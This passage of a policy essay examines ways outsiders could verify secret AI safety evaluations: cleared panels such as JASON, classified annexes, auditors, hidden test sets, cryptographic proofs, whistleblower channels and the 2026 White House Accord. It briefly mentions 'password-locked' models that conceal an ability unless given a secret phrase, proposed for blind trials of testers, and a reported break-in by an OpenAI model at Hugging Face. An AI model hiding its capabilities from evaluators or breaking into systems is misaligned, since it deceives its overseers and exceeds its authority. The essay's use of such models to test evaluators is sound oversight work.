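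Outsiders can still demonstrate a problem in a released model without seeing the secret assessment, as Blaze did with Clipper. But Blaze's result plainly contradicted what Clipper's designers intended. If a researcher showed that a reviewed model could break into a well-defended network, outsiders couldn't tell whether the NSA had missed the ability or had found it and the developer had released the model anyway.

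## How can outsiders check work they may not publish?

When the public can't see a test, it has to rely on people who can, as it did with the five experts who examined the Clipper chip's cipher. The government and its critics have tried or proposed many such arrangements. Their value depends on who chooses the reviewers, whether the reviewers can disagree in public, and whether outsiders learn how often the test is wrong.

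### Cleared reviewers and the age of plutonium

A cleared reviewer is an outside expert who gets a security clearance to examine secret work. The best-known American group is JASON, a panel of mostly academic scientists that dates from 1960. Its members do most of their work in an annual summer study for agencies such as the Defense and Energy Departments. About half of their reports are unclassified, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *JASON studies*.

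JASON has repeatedly studied how long plutonium pits last. A pit is the core of a nuclear weapon, and radioactive decay slowly damages it. If pits wear out soon, the United States has to replace them. The NNSA, which maintains the stockpile, plans to make 80 pits a year, and its working cost estimate for one of the two factories is $25 billion. But the detailed evidence on how ageing affects each weapon is classified.

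In 2006 the weapons laboratories estimated that most plutonium pits would last at least 85 years (Arms Control Wonk, 2006). Congress had ordered JASON to review that work, and JASON put the minimum for most types at 100 years. It had reported earlier phases of the review only in classified form, but its final summary gave the public this figure. Nearly all current pits date from 1978 to 1989, so outsiders could calculate that they would reach 85 years between 2063 and 2074, and 100 between 2078 and 2089. When Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel told legislators in 2014 that ageing was one reason to make new pits, the basis for his concern was classified, according to Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*. The public could at least compare his claim with JASON's figure.

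JASON's next public report, a 2019 letter, was much less useful. It urged the government to re-establish pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible". Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) points out that JASON had said it lacked time for a full study. One critic complained in Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* that the letter contained "no data at all on anything". But the letter did call for research to determine when ageing might become unacceptable, and Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland inferred from this that nobody yet knew.

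JASON finished a full study in March 2026. The Union of Concerned Scientists requested the two-page summary under FOIA and received it with all the findings blanked out, although the title page was marked "Unclassified". The group noted in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) that the public could read the summaries of both earlier studies. The NNSA cited Exemption 5 for the redactions, which covers internal advice, rather than the exemption for classified information. It released the summary's text on August 7, about three weeks after the group publicised the redactions. It still withholds the full report, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026).

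JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) found that plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes seen so far don't call present performance into question. It also warned that some statistical analyses of old data were risky and needed rigorous outside review. But the summary gives no lifetimes, so readers can't update the 2006 arithmetic. Nuclear Watch New Mexico went too far when it concluded that little, if anything, had changed since 2006. JASON reported ageing effects that earlier tests had not shown, and it supported having some capacity to make pits in case of future problems.

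JASON is unusually independent in that its members choose new members themselves, but this independence is fragile because sponsors pay for its work. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended its contract after JASON refused to admit people the agency had proposed. In 2019 the Pentagon abruptly declined to renew JASON's contract, and members of Congress protested in a letter (U.S. Congress, 2019). Exchange Monitor reported that the NNSA kept the group going while JASON was studying plutonium for it. The NNSA was paying for a review that could undermine one of its most expensive programmes.

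A similar panel could examine the NSA's classified benchmark. Congress could order the panel to publish certain numbers, listed before the review begins, so that the agency couldn't choose what to release after seeing the results. The most useful number would be the share of models with hidden abilities that the testers catch. Researchers can already train "password-locked" models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The panel could mix 20 of these with harmless models and count how many the testers caught. If they caught 18, the estimated catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. Publishing "18 of 20" would give an attacker almost no help. The estimate would be imperfect, since a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

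### Public reports with classified annexes

An agency can also publish a report and put the secret parts in an annex for cleared readers. In July 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies did this for the warrantless surveillance programme that had troubled Senator Rockefeller. Their 38-page public report still criticised the programme's early legal analysis and found that most intelligence officials struggled to name specific cases where the programme had helped.

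The public report also mentioned "Other Intelligence Activities" that it could not describe. These included the bulk collection of phone records that Edward Snowden revealed four years later. Legislators with access to the classified report could read about the collection in 2009, but other readers could not tell whether the phrase referred to a technical detail or the most controversial part of the programme.

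A secret annex works best if the same people write it and the public report, and state publicly whether the annex would change any conclusion. That would have helped with the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq, whose public version left out the agencies' dissents. For an AI test, the public report could give the procedure, the catch rate and any disagreement among the testers, and the annex could contain the test items and the threshold. The agency's classification staff would still decide which objections were safe to publish.

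### Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office

An inspector general audits an agency from inside and reports to its head and Congress. The NSA and the Commerce Department each have one, with access to records that no FOIA requester could get. The President appoints both, subject to Senate confirmation, and can remove them. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later found that the dismissals broke the law requiring notice to Congress, but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued.

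The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the agencies it audits can't dismiss its staff. It accepts requests from a committee's senior minority member as well as its chair, which lets the minority start an inquiry without a subpoena. It can also publish findings from classified work. For example, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* is an unclassified summary of a classified briefing that its staff gave to the House Armed Services Committee on the ageing of plutonium pits.

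GAO has much less access to intelligence agencies. The Justice Department has long argued that GAO has no authority to review intelligence activities. In 2008 GAO's head, David Walker, told senators that his staff still had office space at the NSA but didn't use it because Congress wasn't asking for any work there. A review of CAISI's unpublished evaluations would be easier to arrange because CAISI is not an intelligence agency.

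Auditors are good at checking whether staff followed their own procedures. They could find out whether anyone changed the threshold between models, or whether White House officials edited a tester's conclusions, as critics of CAISI's new reporting arrangement fear. They are less able to judge whether a hacking test was hard enough, and would probably need to hire specialists for that. Both offices can publish unfavourable findings once the agency has checked the text for classified information.

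### Declassification dates

Executive Order 13526 automatically declassifies records of lasting historical value after 25 years unless an exemption applies. In practice, agencies usually review the records first, and archivists must process them before the public can read them.

In 2016, Congress set one time limit on withholding unclassified records by barring agencies from using the deliberative process privilege for records that are at least 25 years old. If that privilege were the only obstacle to releasing the voluntary framework of July 31, 2026, outsiders could read it in the summer of 2051.

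Officials could do much better within the existing rules, because the order lets them tie release to an event instead of a date. The NSA could schedule a model's score for release when the developer retires the model, and a test item for release when testers replace it. Outsiders could then compare old verdicts with what the models turned out to be able to do, and slowly learn how often the test had been wrong. They would always learn this too late to affect a decision about the model in question.

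### Directive 189

Under President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (1985), federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government should classify the work. The directive allows no other restrictions except those set by statute. It followed a series of disputes over unclassified science. In 1982, for example, the Defense Department's objections led authors to withdraw about 100 unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego.

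This helps outsiders because the government has to make a decision and take responsibility for it, which an agency avoids if it just holds back an unclassified paper. JASON defended the directive in a 2019 report for the National Science Foundation and advised against using labels such as Controlled Unclassified Information to restrict basic research.

The all-or-nothing rule works badly when a result would help many researchers but a few people could use it to do harm. Two teams had made bird flu spread between ferrets, and in late 2011 a federal advisory board asked them to leave their methods out of their papers. Officials considered giving the details only to scientists who needed them, but never set up a workable system. The board approved revised papers in 2012, and journals published them with the methods.

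Directive 189 would not lift the limits on publishing most AI evaluations. It covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and excludes proprietary work such as a company's testing of its own product. It probably also excludes a government test of an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. The directive is presidential policy, so a researcher can't easily enforce it in court. It would most clearly protect a university team that used federal money to develop a new way of drawing out a model's abilities.

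### Secret questions with public methods

A tester can publish its methods and scores while keeping the questions private. In July 2026, NIST announced a platform of this general kind, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use "exclusive data" to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

NIST has long experience with this design. In its tests of facial recognition, companies submit software and NIST runs it on images they have never seen. NIST then publishes error rates for each named product, which the public can use without seeing the images. A 2019 report covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that many of them matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often for some ethnic groups than for others.

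NIST could measure those error rates because it knew who was in each photograph. Nobody knows with equal certainty whether a model is dangerous. A hidden test can show that a model solved 40% of the problems, but readers still have to trust that the problems measure the right thing and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Outside experts could check the problems by inspecting a sample, which they should select at random themselves because an agency could pick its best work. Blind trials with password-locked models would help check whether the testers can draw out a model's full ability.

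NIST's staff choose the test data, and the design doesn't in itself give anyone a right to publish a dissent. The design's main strength is that the same test can be run on many developers' models, which would restore some of the common baseline that researchers lost when CAISI's reports stopped.

### Supervised access for researchers

Some researchers want to run their own tests instead of relying on somebody else's. The US Census Bureau has let outside researchers work with confidential records for decades. They submit a proposal, swear an oath of secrecy backed by criminal penalties, and analyse the data in a secure room or over a protected connection. Staff check the results before release, but only for details that could identify a person or business, and the bureau can't block a finding on the grounds that it dislikes the conclusion.

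An AI version could let a vetted academic test a model with its safeguards off, on a network that records every exchange. The academic could take away scores and statistics but not working attack code. This would address one of the main complaints about system cards, that outsiders can't repeat the tests. The error rates of the academic's test could become public, though those of the NSA's tests would stay secret.

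If developers decide which researchers get access, they can turn away likely critics or stop renewing their access. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators decide which researchers may study data from large online platforms. A platform can object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, but the regulator rules on the objection. A similar rule for AI models would protect critics better than the access developers grant voluntarily today. It would do little to help foreign researchers study a model on a classified network.

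### Cryptographic proof that a test took place

Cryptography can remove some of the need to trust the tester. The simplest tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Suppose an agency plans to flag any model that breaches eight of 20 test networks. Before the test, it runs the threshold through a hash function, which turns text into a short, scrambled code, and publishes the code. If it reveals the threshold years later, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the threshold hasn't changed.

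The agency would have to add a long random number to the threshold before scrambling it. There are only 21 possible thresholds, from 0 to 20, so without the random number anyone could compute all the codes and see which one matched the published code. The agency should also publish a numbered commitment before every run. Otherwise, it could test a model five times and announce only the best result.

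A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In 2014, Princeton researchers proposed a physical version for nuclear disarmament that would let an inspector confirm a warhead is genuine without learning its design. The host secretly loads each radiation detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. If a detector should record 300 particles and the total is 1,000, it starts at 700. A genuine warhead therefore produces identical readings, which reveal nothing about its design. The inspector randomly chooses which loaded detectors to use on which warhead, so a host who prepared special ones for a fake would risk exposure.

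For an AI test, an agency would commit to the model, the questions and the threshold, and then produce a mathematical proof that this model scored below this threshold on these questions. The difficulty is cost. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo needed almost 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. If each proof covered 2,000 tokens, a hacking attempt of 50 million tokens would need 25,000 proofs:

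25,000 × 15 minutes ≈ 260 days

Many machines could share the work of producing the proof, and newer methods may be much faster, but frontier models are much larger. The proof would also have to cover the simulated network that the model attacks. A chip that signs a record of the software it ran would require less computation, but outsiders would have to trust the chip's maker.

Cryptographic proofs of this kind don't show whether the test was any good. A proof can be valid even if the model scored below the threshold on only 20 weak questions. Cryptography therefore works best alongside human review. A panel with security clearances could judge the questions, and outsiders could then use the proofs to confirm that the agency gave every model the same ones.

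### Protected channels for whistleblowers

All these arrangements can miss misconduct that only insiders notice, such as a manager telling staff to rerun a test until the model passes. Whether an insider can safely report it depends on the employer and on whether the information is classified.

Most federal employees, including CAISI's, may disclose a substantial danger to public safety, even to a reporter, unless a statute specifically forbids it or the information is classified. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a journalist in 2003 that the government was cutting protection on long flights to save money. His agency dismissed him for revealing sensitive but unclassified information. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015 because an agency regulation, not a statute, had prohibited the disclosure. A CAISI tester who revealed an unclassified finding might have the same defence if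 the finding contained no trade secrets, but MacLean's ruling came almost nine years after he lost his job.

NSA employees don't have this protection. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. This procedure nearly failed in 2019, when the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The committees found out because the inspector general told them it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

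California's SB 53 protects private developers' employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The law would not let an employee give a classified test result to a state official. Whistleblowers can reveal that something went wrong, but the public can't infer much from an absence of reports.

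### The White House Accord's auditors

The newest arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers the companies' own safety controls. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed it on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

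The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

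The public doesn't know what the auditors may disclose. Under the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), they assess whether controls are "operating as intended" and report to the board committee. No published term requires or entitles them to release a report, so what they may disclose probably depends on each company's contract. California's SB 53 may make a little more information public, because it requires developers to report their use of outside evaluators.

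Each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor. The Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what counts as independent, as Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help design a company's controls and then review them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of scope. Desai's company sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism seems right. Financial auditing had similar problems until Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. The board reported that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it examined in 2023. It picks many audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates the general failure rate, but AI auditing has no comparable figure.

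Auditors who know the subject and have no ties to the companies will be hard to find. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading developers. One outside investigator of the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face is married to a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, the group involved, says it takes no money from frontier developers and that the board appointment came after the investigation ended. A large accounting firm would have fewer such ties but less experience testing models.

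Even an excellent auditor would be checking only a company's controls. The Accord gives nobody outside the government a way to check the NSA's benchmark or CAISI's unpublished results.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewers | Can they publish dissent? | Do the test's error rates become known? | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared panel such as JASON | The panel itself, but the sponsor controls the contract | Only what the agency releases | Possibly, through blind trials | The agency withholds the summary or drops the panel |
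| Public report with classified annex | The agency, or Congress by law | Yes, in the unclassified part | Only if the authors put them there | The annex hides the main point |
| Inspectors general | Mostly the President | Yes, after classification review | Rarely | Dismissal |
| GAO | GAO, usually at Congress's request | Yes, after classification review | Rarely | Intelligence agencies refuse access |
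| Declassification dates | Nobody | Old dissents become readable | Eventually | Release comes too late |
| Directive 189 | Journals and other scientists | Yes | Yes, for published research | Most AI evaluations fall outside it |
| Secret questions, public methods | The testing agency | No special right | Partly | The questions measure the wrong thing |
| Supervised researcher access | The developer, an agency or a regulator | Yes, after a confidentiality check | For the researcher's own tests | Critics can't get in |
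| Cryptographic proof | Nobody; anyone can verify it | Not applicable | No | A valid proof of a weak test |
| Whistleblower channels | Whistleblowers come forward themselves | To officials; sometimes to the press | Only by chance | Retaliation, or a blocked complaint |
| Accord auditors | The company under audit | Not publicly known | No known requirement | A narrow scope and a private report |
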